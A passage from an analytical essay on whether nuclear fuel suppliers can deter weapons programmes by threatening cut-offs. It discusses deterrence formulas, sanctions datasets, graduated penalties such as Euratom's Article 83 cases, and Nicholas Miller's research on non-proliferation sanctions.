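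In Fearon's model, leaders who use either method never bluff, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. For a supplier, the corresponding danger is presumably having to carry out cut-offs it would rather have avoided.

However, the threat should deter only if backing down would carry a substantial penalty. In the experiments in Quek (2020), *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, tying hands, or arranging to face a penalty for backing down, made a threat more believable when the penalty was large, but a small penalty worked no better than none. Quek also notes that earlier research on costly signals in international politics has produced mixed results. If governments behave like the participants in these experiments, section 129 of the US Atomic Energy Act may add less to the chance of punishment than its wording implies, because a president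 can avoid the cut-off by making no finding.

An announcement can also reduce misunderstanding. In the simplest bargaining models of sanctions, both sides have all the relevant information and can divide what they are disputing. Nobody imposes sanctions in these models, because the target either gives in to the threat or never receives one. Sanctions occur in models that add complications such as uncertainty about the other side's resolve. A supplier that publishes the trigger and the penalty leaves a potential violator with less to guess about. Officials in that country who oppose a weapons programme can also use the announcement to show their leaders what the country would lose by pursuing one.

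Finally, an announcement leaves less room for haggling after a breach. Both sides lose from a cut-off, so both could gain from a settlement. The violator might let inspectors visit one disputed site in return for continued fuel, and keep the rest of its programme. A government that expects such a bargain will take the threat less seriously from the beginning. If the penalty is fixed, the supplier has nothing to bargain with and the violator has less reason to try.

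### What an announcement costs

The same rigidity can hurt the supplier. After a breach, it may want to offer continued deliveries in exchange for wider inspections, or to keep supplying an ally that is at war, and a binding commitment would prevent both. A supplier that must act on every finding will also act on mistaken ones, which is one argument for penalties that increase in steps.

A published trigger also lets a government work out how far it can go without losing supply. Suppose a full weapons programme is worth 10 and would trigger the cut-off, while some preparatory research is worth 4 and would not. A threat that carries an average loss of 10.8 deters the full programme, but the government can still do the research and gain 4. A vaguer threat might have made it hesitate over both. The minimum right of return in American agreements has this weakness because it does not cover a state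 that cheats while formally keeping its safeguards. Drafters could set the trigger lower, but they would risk penalising mere confusion of the kind found in South Korea and Egypt.

The most serious drawback of a standing commitment may be that it gives the target years to prepare, while a threat made in a crisis gives it only weeks. In the example above, the supplier and the inspectors raised the average loss from 7.2 to 10.8 by making punishment certain and improving detection. The loss falls back to 7.2 if the government uses the extra time either to buy one more year's worth of fuel or to line up a second supplier and so shorten the substitution time by a year.

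Trade figures are consistent with this kind of preparation. Afesorgbor (2019), in *The impact of economic sanctions on international trade*, studied sanctions between 1960 and 2009 with a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries mainly from the size of their economies and the distance between them. Trade fell when governments imposed sanctions but rose when they only threatened them, and the same was true of trade in food and medicines. Afesorgbor suggests that companies on both sides may have stockpiled before the sanctions came.

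Like companies, governments prepare for cut-offs. Glenn (2023) describes how Russia worked to protect itself against further sanctions after it annexed Crimea in 2014 and before its full-scale invasion in 2022. According to *Economic coercion and the problem of sanctions-proofing* (Cilizoglu and Bapat, 2020), a government can also borrow abroad to withstand the damage. Some governments get interest-free capital from friendly states, while others have to pay market rates, which may be so high that giving in is their only option. Clayton and colleagues leave advance preparation out of their model, but acknowledge that this affects the results.

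Preparation costs money, though, and the buyer must pay before it knows whether it will need the protection. A country that suddenly orders several years' worth of fuel may also attract the attention it wants to avoid. A supplier could respond by delivering only what the reactors need each year, but honest customers would have less protection against ordinary interruptions and might look for a more generous seller.

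### Threatened and imposed sanctions

Research on sanctions in general offers some evidence that threats can work without being carried out. Scholars long studied mostly sanctions that governments had imposed, and these had a poor record. In the best-known collection of cases, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, 34 percent succeeded, and only five of the 116 cases ended at the threat stage. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argued that a selection effect made sanctions look weaker than they were, because a target that would rather give in than endure sanctions has reason to do so before they begin.

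To test this, Drezner needed threats that other researchers could observe. Threats about security are often secret, and a government that gives in to one does not want to publicize it. He therefore used 195 cases in which the United States had threatened or imposed sanctions over trade barriers, labour standards or environmental protection, areas where American procedures made threats official and public. He counted a case as a success only if the target made significant concessions and carried them out.

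| Subject of the dispute | Cases | Success when only threatened | Success when imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 86 | 56% | 33% |
| Labour standards | 33 | 58% | 0% |
| Environmental protection | 76 | 92% | 53% |
| All | 195 | 67% | 42% |

In 69 percent of the cases, the United States never imposed sanctions, and these cases succeeded considerably more often than the rest. The difference is statistically significant overall, but among trade disputes alone it narrowly misses even the loosest standard commonly used. In the environmental cases, many governments misjudged the chance of punishment and changed their policies within days of the sanctions starting, once they realised that Washington had not been bluffing.

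By the time a government imposes sanctions, most targets that were willing to give in have already done so, and the stubborn ones are left. The gap therefore does not mean that threatening is more effective than acting, but the figures do show that counting only imposed sanctions underestimates what the threat achieves.

It is less clear how far the result applies to nuclear weapons, since none of the 195 cases concerned security. A government gives up much less by changing its fishing rules than by abandoning a bomb. Drezner replies that higher stakes would lower the overall success rate, but that most successes should still come at the threat stage. This is reasonable, but a nuclear supplier most needs to know how often the threat would succeed at all, and Drezner concedes that it would succeed less often.

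*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes a larger dataset of the same name (TIES), which includes security disputes. Governments imposed sanctions in 845 of its 1,412 cases and only threatened them in the other 567. If negotiated settlements count as successes and unknown outcomes as failures, threats succeeded in 262 of the cases that ended at that stage (about 46 percent), and imposed sanctions succeeded in 314 (about 37 percent). The difference is in the same direction as Drezner's but much smaller.

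TIES also offers some support for other parts of the formula. If settlements are not counted as successes, 51 percent of the cases with several sanctioning states succeeded, against 31 percent of those with one. A likely reason is that the target takes longer to find a substitute when its other suppliers have joined in, although states may also find it easier to agree on sanctions that are more likely to work. *Using the Carrot as the Stick* reports that Bapat and colleagues, using the same data, found threats of severe costs far more effective than threats of milder ones.

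However, TIES does not test standing commitments, because Morgan and colleagues deliberately left most of them out. They point out that the United States in a sense threatens to sanction any country that explodes a nuclear device or sponsors terrorists. Most countries would never have done either, so counting each of them as a success would greatly exaggerate the power of threats. The dataset includes such a law only for countries that are already violating it when it passes, or that break it later, starting on the day they do so. It therefore omits any country that considered a weapon but held back because of the law. Finding such countries requires a different kind of study, such as *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), which looks at decisions to start nuclear programmes.

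### Supply has to continue for those who comply

So far the formula has assumed that a country which keeps its promises also keeps its supply. Suppose the country believes instead that there is some chance, r, that the supplier will cut it off anyway, perhaps over another quarrel or after a change of government. It then risks the loss whether it cheats or not, and only the additional risk from cheating can deter it. If a cheat that escapes punishment runs the same risk as an honest state, the condition becomes:

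p × q × (1 − r) × L × (T − S) > B

The threat can fail if the country has even a small doubt that complying will protect its supply. In the example, with a 0.6 chance of detection and certain punishment, a 10 percent chance of losing supply even if it complies reduces the average loss from 10.8 to 9.7, which is less than the breach is worth. If the country thinks a cut-off is inevitable, even a very large penalty gives it no reason to comply.

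By making its threat more believable, a supplier may also make the target country doubt that supplies will continue if it complies. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly, 2024) calls this the assurance dilemma. For example, a legislature angry enough to guarantee a cut-off may be reluctant to let trade continue after the country has complied. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* describes a similar effect of power. Greater strength makes a state's threats more credible but its promises of restraint less so, unless it has a reputation for restraint. A standing commitment can help if it binds the supplier both to stop deliveries after a breach and to continue them otherwise. Section 129 does only the first, and the accompanying promise of reliable supply is a statement of policy.

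The political scientist Nicholas Miller believes that the United States has already damaged its threats in this way. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), he writes that Washington at first struggled to convince anyone that it would impose sanctions, a problem largely solved by the laws Congress began passing in the 1970s. Washington then struggled, he argues, to convince states that they would escape punishment if they gave up their weapons programmes. Miller bases this on the treatment of Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran.

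Iran fits his argument best. The United States withdrew from the 2015 agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions even though the evidence showed Iran was complying. Iran later enriched uranium far beyond the agreed limit. Iraq remained under crippling sanctions after it dismantled its banned weapons programmes in the 1990s, but it had obstructed inspectors for years, so other governments could not be sure it had disarmed.

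The other two cases are harder to interpret. North Korea froze its plutonium production for eight years under the Agreed Framework, but it secretly began to enrich uranium during the freeze, and the United States then abandoned the deal. According to Miller, the enrichment began only after the United States had repeatedly delayed promised benefits. Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003 in exchange for sanctions relief and informal security assurances, and in 2011 a NATO air campaign helped overthrow its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. A government might conclude from Libya's case that disarming is dangerous, but it would learn little about whether suppliers keep delivering to customers who comply.

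All four states had already started weapons programmes, so their experience is mainly about reversing a breach. A reactor customer that has never cheated needs its deliveries to continue rather than sanctions to be lifted, and it can better judge the risk of losing them from how the supplier has treated other honest customers. Still, it could reasonably conclude from the Iranian case that an American promise may not outlast the administration that made it, and raise its estimate of r. Miller does not measure how much deterrence the United States has lost, which would be hard to do for the same reason that successful deterrence is hard to see. Pauly treats the negotiations with Iran as a case in which assurance worked. Assurance did help to produce an agreement, but the United States left it after three years.

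CNAS includes Miller's suggestions for making American promises more reliable. He would involve Congress earlier, perhaps by letting it vote against each deal, so that it is less likely to undermine the deal later. He would use government export credits to make sure that sanctions relief brings business quickly. He would also put non-proliferation ahead of other disputes with the same country, even if that means lifting sanctions imposed for other reasons. The last suggestion is probably the most important for a fuel supplier. A supplier may also have good reasons to threaten a cut-off over human rights or a regional war, but each new ground for stopping deliveries makes an honest customer less sure of its fuel and gives it less to lose by cheating.

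## Do penalties that start small and rise work better?

A supplier that cuts off everything at the first violation will sometimes punish an honest customer, because inspectors and the people who keep a country's nuclear accounts make mistakes. Communities that share water, pasture or forest face a similar problem. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that the arrangements that lasted usually began with a light penalty and kept heavy ones in reserve.

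### Ostrom's villages

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) studied common-pool resources, which many people can use and which each user depletes for the rest. The long-lasting arrangements she studied included irrigation communities around Valencia, Murcia and Alicante in Spain, and in the Philippines, where they are called zanjeras. One of the eight features she listed that such arrangements tend to share is graduated sanctions, meaning that other users, or officials who answer to them, impose penalties that depend on the seriousness and circumstances of the offence.

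The first penalty is often small. In one Japanese village, guards caught people cutting poles for their vegetable plots before the common land had officially opened. The offenders said that the village had set the opening date too late and that they would lose their crops if they waited. The guards asked them for a donation to the village school.

Ostrom thought light first penalties worked for several reasons. People who break a rule by mistake or in an emergency will resent a heavy fine and may stop cooperating altogether. A small fine still shows them that someone is watching, and it gives the guards a chance to learn the rule-breakers' reasons. It also reassures everyone else that cheating gets noticed, and most people will keep to a limit if they believe their neighbours do too.

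Her cases cannot show how much the graduated penalties contributed to success. The same communities also had clear boundaries, regular monitoring and rules that the users could change, and the failures she studied lacked several of these features at once. Researchers have used laboratory experiments and computer models to isolate the effect of graduating the penalties.

### Experiments and simulations

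Van Klingeren and Buskens (2024), in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, compared strict and graduated penalties in a laboratory experiment. Participants shared a resource and could punish one another for overusing it. Strict penalties were the same whatever the offender's history, while graduated penalties grew with the offender's record. Some groups chose their system, and the researchers assigned one to the rest. Graduated penalties sustained cooperation better in the long term. The evidence that letting groups choose helps was weaker.

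The words "long term" matter for a fuel supplier. Participants in such a game make the same decision many times, so they can learn from a small penalty and behave better afterwards, but a government may decide only once whether to build a bomb.

Models suggest that the answer also depends on whether players deal only with their neighbours or mix freely. *Strict or Graduated Punishment?* (Shimao and Nakamaru, 2013) examined a public goods game, in which players contribute to a common pot and can give up some of their own payoff to punish those who contribute too little. Here "graduated" means that the penalty grows with the shortfall, not with the offender's record. In simulations of this kind, averaged over 50 runs of a million generations each, players who dealt only with their neighbours reached a cooperation level of 0.99 (out of 1) under very strict punishment and 0.71 under a graduated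 scheme. When players mixed freely, the graduated scheme did better, reaching 0.82 compared with 0.49 under strict punishment.

Other models cover when someone designing penalties would choose to graduate them. Iwasa and Lee state their answer in their title, *Graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous*. A mild penalty deters only some people, and one heavy enough to deter the rest is harsher than the first group needs. If everyone responded alike, the designer could set the one penalty that worked. States that buy reactor fuel differ greatly in what they want and in how easily they could replace a supplier, so this argument is more relevant to them than most laboratory findings.

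Zosh, Pape and colleagues (2024) used a simulated planner to search for the best policy towards computer agents that learn from experience. When the planner could impose fines but not redistribute the proceeds, it chose graduated sanctions only if the agents judged new situations by their similarity to ones they already knew. This may be because such agents can learn from a small fine what penalty a larger offence would bring. Officials presumably reason this way too, but the result shows how much the case for graduated sanctions depends on assumptions about the people facing them.

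### False alarms

The deterrence condition in the previous section assumed that inspectors never accuse an honest state. Suppose they do so with probability f, and the supplier cannot tell the difference. An honest state then risks the cut-off as well, and only the gap between p and f gives it a reason to comply:

(p − f) × q × L × (T − S) > B

In the earlier example, the threat was barely enough to deter a breach worth 10 when punishment was certain. If inspectors also wrongly accuse one honest state in ten, the deterrent margin falls from 10.8 to (0.6 − 0.1) × 18 = 9, and the threat no longer deters the breach. Inspectors could catch more cheats by acting on weaker evidence, but they would also accuse more honest states. Deterrence would improve only if p, the chance of catching a cheat, rose by more than f, the chance of accusing an honest state.

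Raising penalties in steps does not by itself solve this problem. Suppose the first finding brings only a warning, and a second finding, equally unreliable but independent of the first, brings the cut-off. An honest state then loses its supply only one time in a hundred, but a cheating state loses it only 36 times in a hundred, and the margin falls to 6.3.

The light first step helps if the supplier uses it to find out more. Suppose the state must give inspectors wider access after the first finding, and this closer inspection identifies 95 percent of cheats and wrongly implicates 5 percent of honest states. A cheat then loses its supply with probability 0.57 and an honest state with probability 0.005. The margin rises to about 10.2, and the threat deters again.

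| Design | Chance that a cheat is cut off | Chance that an honest state is cut off | Deterrent margin | Deters a breach worth 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at first finding, no false alarms | 0.60 | 0 | 10.8 | Yes |
| Cut-off at first finding, false alarms | 0.60 | 0.10 | 9.0 | No |
| Warning, then cut-off at a second finding of the same quality | 0.36 | 0.01 | 6.3 | No |
| Wider access, then cut-off if the closer inspection confirms the breach | 0.57 | 0.005 | 10.2 | Yes |

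The improvement is easily lost, because the closer inspection takes time. If the government uses that time to add one month's fuel to its stockpile, the possible loss falls from 18 to 17.5 and the margin to 9.9, just below what the breach is worth. The supplier could prevent this by holding back deliveries until the inspectors finish. The delay would do an honest state some harm, but much less than a full cut-off.

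Governments may also be more willing to take a first step if it is light. The IAEA's Board avoided making a non-compliance finding against North Korea in February 1993, but it might have been more willing to make one that led only to more inspections. However, each further step usually needs another decision. If governments have a 0.8 chance of taking each of two steps, the violator has only a 0.64 chance of facing the second.

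### Euratom's four steps

The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which six countries founded in 1957, has one of the oldest systems of rising penalties in nuclear law. Its members set up their own safeguards mainly to import nuclear material from the United States, according to the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *The changing landscape of non proliferation and the EU* (2019). The Americans insisted on checking that their exports stayed in civil use, and the Europeans preferred to do this themselves. Enforcing its own safeguards therefore helped Euratom protect its foreign supply.

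Article 83 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) lets the European Commission impose four sanctions, in order of severity:

- a warning
- the withdrawal of special benefits, such as financial or technical help
- outside administration of the company for up to four months
- the withdrawal of some or all of its nuclear material

These sanctions apply to companies and other operators, not to governments. An order to surrender material is enforceable inside the member states, so the Commission is much more likely to recover it than a foreign supplier with a right of return.

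The Commission used the third step in 1990 against Advanced Nuclear Fuels (ANF), which made reactor fuel at Lingen in West Germany. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990*, staff left a pallet near the store for empty containers and forgot about it. It still held three boxes with about 147 kilograms of low-enriched uranium material. Three days later another employee noticed the radioactivity labels, assumed the containers were empty, and relabelled them as empty. The containers went by lorry to Luxembourg and by cargo plane to Seattle. ANF's American parent company discovered the uranium in a routine radiation check, and ANF told the Commission the next day.

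The Commission accepted that nobody had intended to divert anything. But ANF had exported a significant quantity of uranium without declaring it, and somebody could easily have enriched it further. The Commission decided that a warning would be too light for so serious a breach. It put ANF under administration for four months, for safeguards matters only. The administrators could see every document, give orders to managers and staff, and rewrite the plant's internal rules.

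According to the European Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990), the company had received more than 350 consignments from its parent since 1979 and sent back the empty containers each time without a similar mistake. The Commission still went straight to the third penalty, because Article 83 ranks penalties by severity but does not require the Commission to start with the mildest. The villages Ostrom studied also considered how serious an offence was, but they might have given more weight to the company's clean record.

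The case also shows how an appeal can delay escalating penalties. Under Article 83, an appeal suspends the sanction unless the European Court of Justice orders otherwise. ANF appealed in early October 1990, about six weeks into the four-month administration, and the Court ordered immediate enforcement on 7 December, two weeks before the administration was due to end. ANF had said it did not object to the administrators staying. If it had objected and the Court had not ordered enforcement, the appeal might have kept them out until the Court's judgment in January 1993.

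The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 4 March 1992* concerned a later case at Dounreay in Scotland, where a UK Atomic Energy Authority plant recovered uranium from scrap and ash. In November 1991 a stocktaking revealed an unacceptably large gap between the uranium in the plant's books and the uranium that staff could find. After an internal inquiry and a second stocktaking, the gap shrank until it was not significantly different from zero. Poor measurement and bookkeeping had caused most of the discrepancy. If the first figure had triggered a withdrawal of nuclear material, the operator would have suffered the heaviest penalty for a diversion that apparently never happened.

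The Commission issued a warning. It required a report on the improved accounts within a month of the plant's return to normal operation, and said it would consider a further sanction if the faults continued. In some ways Dounreay had behaved worse than ANF, since Euratom's inspectors had pointed out unrecorded transfers in March 1991 and again after further ones that summer. But the operator had reported the gap itself and closed the plant, so there was no immediate danger of it happening again. The Commission had the discretion to consider this, but that discretion also made the penalty hard to predict.

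Warnings seem to be the usual outcome. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 15 February 2006* warned the operator of Sellafield, a British reprocessing site, over inadequate accounts, without finding that any material had gone missing. In 2021 the Commission warned a Portuguese nuclear research centre for similar reasons. It did not withdraw nuclear material in any of these four cases. Because each case involved a different operator, none of them tested whether a heavier second penalty works after a warning has failed.

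*Nuclear safeguards in the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM)* credits the Commission's powers to inspect, to take governments to court and to punish operators for the fact that no major diversion has come to light. These powers may well have helped, but the treaty exempts material that a member declares for military use, so France could build its bombs without diverting anything, and most other members had little desire for a bomb. Euratom's record is better evidence of how to correct bad bookkeeping than of how to deter a weapons programme.

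### Two rounds of American sanctions

The US Chemical and Biological Weapons Control and Warfare Elimination Act of 1991 penalizes governments in stages. The president must impose the first round of sanctions once he finds that a government has used chemical or biological weapons in violation of international law, or lethal ones against its own people. This round ends most foreign aid, arms sales, government credit and exports of sensitive technology.

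The president then has three months from the finding to certify that the government has stopped using the weapons, has given reliable assurances that it will not use them again and will admit impartial inspectors. If he cannot, he must impose at least three of six further measures, which include a ban on nearly all American exports other than food, limits on imports and bank loans, and a downgrading of diplomatic relations. He can waive sanctions in either round on national security grounds.

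In March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The United States found Russia responsible that August and imposed the first round of sanctions, with exemptions for areas such as space cooperation and passenger aircraft safety. Russia denied any involvement and did not meet the conditions for avoiding a second round, which was due in November 2018. President Trump did not order that round until August 2019. It barred American banks from some lending to the Russian government, committed the United States to oppose international development loans to Russia, and tightened export controls on goods useful for chemical and biological weapons.

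A year later the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from a nerve agent of the same family. The United States blamed Russia, which again denied it. In March 2021 the United States imposed the first round of penalties again, because the law's second step punishes a government for failing to correct its behaviour rather than for offending again. Russia had already lost most of what the first round takes away.

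We can't learn from the two poisonings how many governments the law has deterred, because it failed to deter either one. But other governments could see that the heavier round of penalties came nine months late and in a fairly mild form, which would give them reason to take the threat of heavier penalties less seriously.

The United States applied the law to Sudan in 2025. It found in April that Sudan's army-led government had used chemical weapons the year before, which Sudan denied, and the first round of penalties took effect in late June. Sudan then had about a month to meet the conditions before the second round was due. It also had little to lose from the first round, because after decades under various American sanctions it bought little from the United States. Raising penalties in steps depends on the target still receiving something from the United States.

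### Help before punishment

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, starts more gently. In 1992 its members adopted a list of possible responses to non-compliance. The first is assistance, such as money, training and help with collecting data. The second is a caution. The third is suspension of rights under the treaty, including rights to trade in the chemicals and receive funds.

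In practice, a country that misses its target agrees to a plan with yearly limits. In their decision, the members typically promise help while the country keeps to the plan, and warn that if it falls behind, they may make sure exporters stop supplying it with the chemical. The cut-off is therefore announced in advance, but the members can still decide whether to carry it out.

Russia went through an early version of the procedure. In 1995 it told the other members that it could not stop making the main ozone-depleting chemicals by the 1996 deadline. The other members supported international funding on the condition that Russia made progress, and restricted its exports of the chemicals over its objections. Russia ended production in 2000, after foreign donors paid its factories to close. Dozens of developing countries have since gone through the procedure, and most have returned to compliance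 without losing any rights.

The threat was only partly responsible for this. Most of the countries had fallen behind because they lacked money or administrative capacity, and help addressed that cause directly. Industry had also developed substitutes, so compliance became cheaper with time. South Korea and Egypt are closer nuclear parallels, because Carlson traced their undeclared activities partly to poor training and weak regulation. Technical help would be much less effective with a government that was deliberately hiding an enrichment plant.

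### When the first step is too cheap

The obvious objection to a light first penalty is that it encourages governments to test the rules. Suppose the first finding carries a penalty of only 2, and the cut-off follows only if the violation continues. With a 0.6 chance of detection, the state's expected loss is 1.2. If some early research towards a weapon is worth 4 on the same scale, the state can start, wait to see whether inspectors notice, and stop if they do, keeping what its scientists have learned. Iklé described this gamble, in which the cheat can win but hardly lose.

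A small penalty can make violations more common. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa and had six introduce a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled at those six, and it stayed high after they dropped the fine. The parents seem to have felt less obligation to the teachers once they could treat the fine as the price of extra childcare. A state might likewise feel freer to refuse an inspection if the penalty is a brief loss of technical assistance, especially if the assistance resumes without the state correcting the violation.

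Drafters can limit this risk by allowing a heavier first penalty for a grave breach, as Article 83 does, and by counting earlier offences, which the American law does not. They can also keep each penalty in place until the state has corrected the breach, so that it cannot simply accept the penalty and carry on as before. All three measures make the system less lenient, and the first gives officials more to argue about.

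Results from villages, students and firms apply only partly to states. *The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems*, a chapter hosted by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, explains how a group can enforce fines, or even apologies, without a central authority. An offender will accept the penalty if it gains more by staying in the group than it could outside. Villagers who depend on one canal usually have no good alternative, and ANF could not leave Euratom's jurisdiction without closing its plant. But a state can leave the NPT on three months' notice, and one with its own enrichment plant may not need its suppliers. Even a light penalty may give such a state a reason to leave, and a heavier one later may come too late to keep it in the treaty.

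The damage from a safeguards violation is also harder to undo. An overgrazed pasture can recover from a few offences while the village works out whether a user is careless or greedy, and students in an experiment lose a few euros. Once a state has made enough material for a bomb, a fine cannot return it to its earlier position.

States resemble Ostrom's villagers in making honest mistakes and resenting penalties they think unfair. For late reports, faulty accounts and unexplained discrepancies, a light first step with closer inspection is therefore probably better than an immediate cut-off, provided deliveries pause while inspectors work. But after a nuclear test or the expulsion of inspectors, there is little doubt about what has happened, so a supplier gains almost nothing by starting with a warning, and every month of further deliveries adds to the violator's stockpile.

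## Has the standing threat kept states from starting weapons programmes?

Suppose five governments each think a nuclear weapon would be worth 10 units to them, and a sixth has no use for one. All six buy from the same supplier, but a cut-off would hurt some much more than others. Inspectors catch every weapons programme. At first the governments put the chance of a cut-off at 0.2, because the supplier has rarely imposed one. Then the supplier passes a law requiring a cut-off, and they raise their estimate to 0.9. Each government starts a programme if the weapon is worth more to it than the harm from a cut-off multiplied by the chance of one.

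| State | Value of a weapon | Loss if cut off | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | Average loss 8, starts | Average loss 36, holds back |
| B | 10 | 20 | Average loss 4, starts | Average loss 18, holds back |
| C | 10 | 15 | Average loss 3, starts | Average loss 13.5, holds back |
| D | 10 | 5 | Average loss 1, starts | Average loss 4.5, starts |
| E | 10 | 2 | Average loss 0.4, starts | Average loss 1.8, starts |
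| F | 0 | 40 | Average loss 8, holds back | Average loss 36, holds back |

The law reduces the number of programmes from five to two. But because of the selection effect, the only punishments on record after the law will be those of D and E, which it failed to deter.

Counting every state without a bomb as a success would be no better, because outsiders can't tell F from A. Better evidence of deterrence would be that, after the law, states with a lot to lose no longer started weapons programmes, while those with little to lose started them as often as before.

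The law may also stop some programmes that have already begun. A state that started its programme when punishment seemed unlikely now faces a loss it did not expect, and it might give up the programme if that would save its supply. Sanctions on existing programmes should therefore succeed occasionally, mostly against states that depend on the supply and misjudged the risk.

### Dependent states after 1976

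In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller argues that since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat believable, sanctions have deterred states that depend on the United States from starting weapons programmes but have failed to stop programmes already under way. He analysed a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, compiled a dataset of American non-proliferation sanctions, and studied the weapons programmes of South Korea and Taiwan. His *Stopping the Bomb* (2018) extends the argument with case studies of Taiwan, Pakistan, Iran and France.

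In a roundtable on Miller's book (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), Andrew Coe writes that Miller measures a country's dependence by its trade with the United States, the economic and military aid it receives, and the American troops on its territory. Miller then compares the years before and after 1976, when Congress began to write such penalties into law.

This comparison is the best feature of the design. A country with close American ties might have no interest in a bomb because the United States protects it. But Miller finds that dependence on the United States goes with restraint mainly after 1976, whether or not he accounts for NPT membership. Protection alone does not explain this pattern well, because many countries had that protection before 1976 too.

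Sanctions on existing programmes have usually failed, as one would expect from the selection effect. By Miller's count, they succeeded in three of 22 cases, or about 14 percent. The failures include South Africa from 1975 to 1982 and North Korea from 2002. Matthew Fuhrmann, another reviewer in the roundtable, explains that a government may still change course if it did not expect sanctions or underestimated the harm they would do. South Korea and Taiwan gave up programmes they had started before the American laws existed. Iraq and, for a time, Iran gave way under international sanctions that were probably broader than they had expected.

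According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since. The second figure is a little low, since Iraq, Iran and Syria all began programmes between 1980 and 2000 in the data Miller uses. In his doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) attributes most of the decline in new programmes to the threat of sanctions. None of the three countries was an American ally, which fits his argument.

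By a rough calculation, if new programmes had continued at the earlier rate, perhaps eight more would have started by 2000. Seven of the 17 countries that pursued a weapon at some point after 1954 obtained one, so eight more programmes might have produced three or four more nuclear powers. This is in addition to any countries that started programmes but gave them up because of American pressure. The number could be larger if the rate would otherwise have risen as the technology spread, or much smaller if other changes explain the decline.

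### What else changed in the 1970s

Several other obstacles to acquiring nuclear weapons arose around the same time as the American laws. The NPT came into force in 1970, and the main nuclear exporters began meeting in London in 1975. Julia Macdonald, also writing in the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues, accepts that the exporters' controls are consistent with Miller's argument but doubts that anyone can easily separate their effect from that of American sanctions.

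The controls might not have produced the same pattern, however, because they made equipment harder to buy for every country without a bomb, including those with few American ties. If they were the main cause of the decline, new programmes should have become rarer both among states that depended on the United States and among those that did not. But countries that relied on American reactors may also have relied more on imports of sensitive equipment, and the controls would then have affected them more.

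The treaty is harder to rule out. Miller accounts for whether each country had joined, but Fuhrmann points out that the treaty may have changed behaviour simply by existing, since every government then knew what others would regard as a violation. It may also have made sanctions easier to justify, and so more likely. Researchers could try to separate the treaty's effect from that of the sanctions threat by adding a variable for the years after 1970, but it would differ from the 1976 variable only in the six years between those dates, which are too few for a reliable comparison when new weapons programmes are so rare.

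Coe thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union. In earlier work with Jane Vaynman, he argued that the two superpowers colluded. If the United States had let its allies acquire bombs, the Soviet Union would have let its own allies do the same, and both would have lost influence over those allies without gaining much on each other. Both therefore did better by denying nuclear weapons to everyone. On this account, American laws cannot explain the restraint of countries in the Soviet sphere. For countries outside it, collusion may have strengthened the American threat, because the Soviet Union was the most obvious alternative supplier of fuel. A buyer that could not turn to Moscow after a breach would have taken longer to replace its American supply.

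The way Miller measures dependence makes it hard to separate fear of sanctions from the effect of alliances. A country could lose American troops and military aid by building a bomb, but both also reduce its need for one. If American protection had become more reliable after 1976, the resulting restraint could look like fear of sanctions in Miller's test. But after the American withdrawal from Vietnam, several Asian allies had reason to think that protection had become less reliable, so their restraint is stronger evidence that the threat of sanctions deterred them.

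### Countries that run on imported fuel

Many experts have expected nuclear power to spread nuclear weapons, because it gives a country trained engineers, plutonium in its spent fuel and an excuse to buy enrichment or reprocessing equipment. In a 2017 article, Miller argued that it also gives outsiders more leverage over that country. When he wrote, 31 countries had operating nuclear power stations, but only 12 made fuel rods for light-water reactors, the most common type. Eleven of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, as did all five leading reactor exporters.

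In the deterrence condition above, a nuclear power programme would raise L, the yearly loss from a cut-off. Miller also found signs that it raises the chances of detection and punishment. In 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries pursuing weapons, analysts underestimated the weapons programme 51.5 percent of the time when the country had no power reactor, but only 14.8 percent of the time when it had one or was building one. The United States also had sanctions on countries with nuclear power programmes in 29 percent of the years in which they were pursuing a bomb, compared with 8.9 percent for countries without nuclear power.

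But the analysts did not become much more accurate. They overestimated a country's progress towards a bomb in 48.1 percent of assessments when it had a nuclear power programme, compared with 15.2 percent when it had none. Exaggerating a real weapons programme is less serious than accusing an innocent state. But if reactors also make analysts too suspicious of honest buyers, the false alarms would weaken the threat. The sample may also be skewed, since governments choose which assessments to declassify.

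Miller then compared how often countries with and without nuclear power began weapons programmes between 1954 and 2000. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if nuclear power had no effect.

| Definition of a nuclear power programme | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme without one | Yearly chance with one | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor in operation | 0.25% | 0.17% | 0.70 |
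| Reactor in operation or under construction | 0.20% | 0.51% | 0.10 |

Under the narrower definition, countries with nuclear power were slightly less likely than others to start a weapons programme, but under the broader one they were more than twice as likely. The percentages correspond to about 15 new weapons programmes in roughly 6,200 country-years (one country observed for one year). Only four of those programmes began in countries with a reactor running or under construction, so reclassifying one country can change the result.

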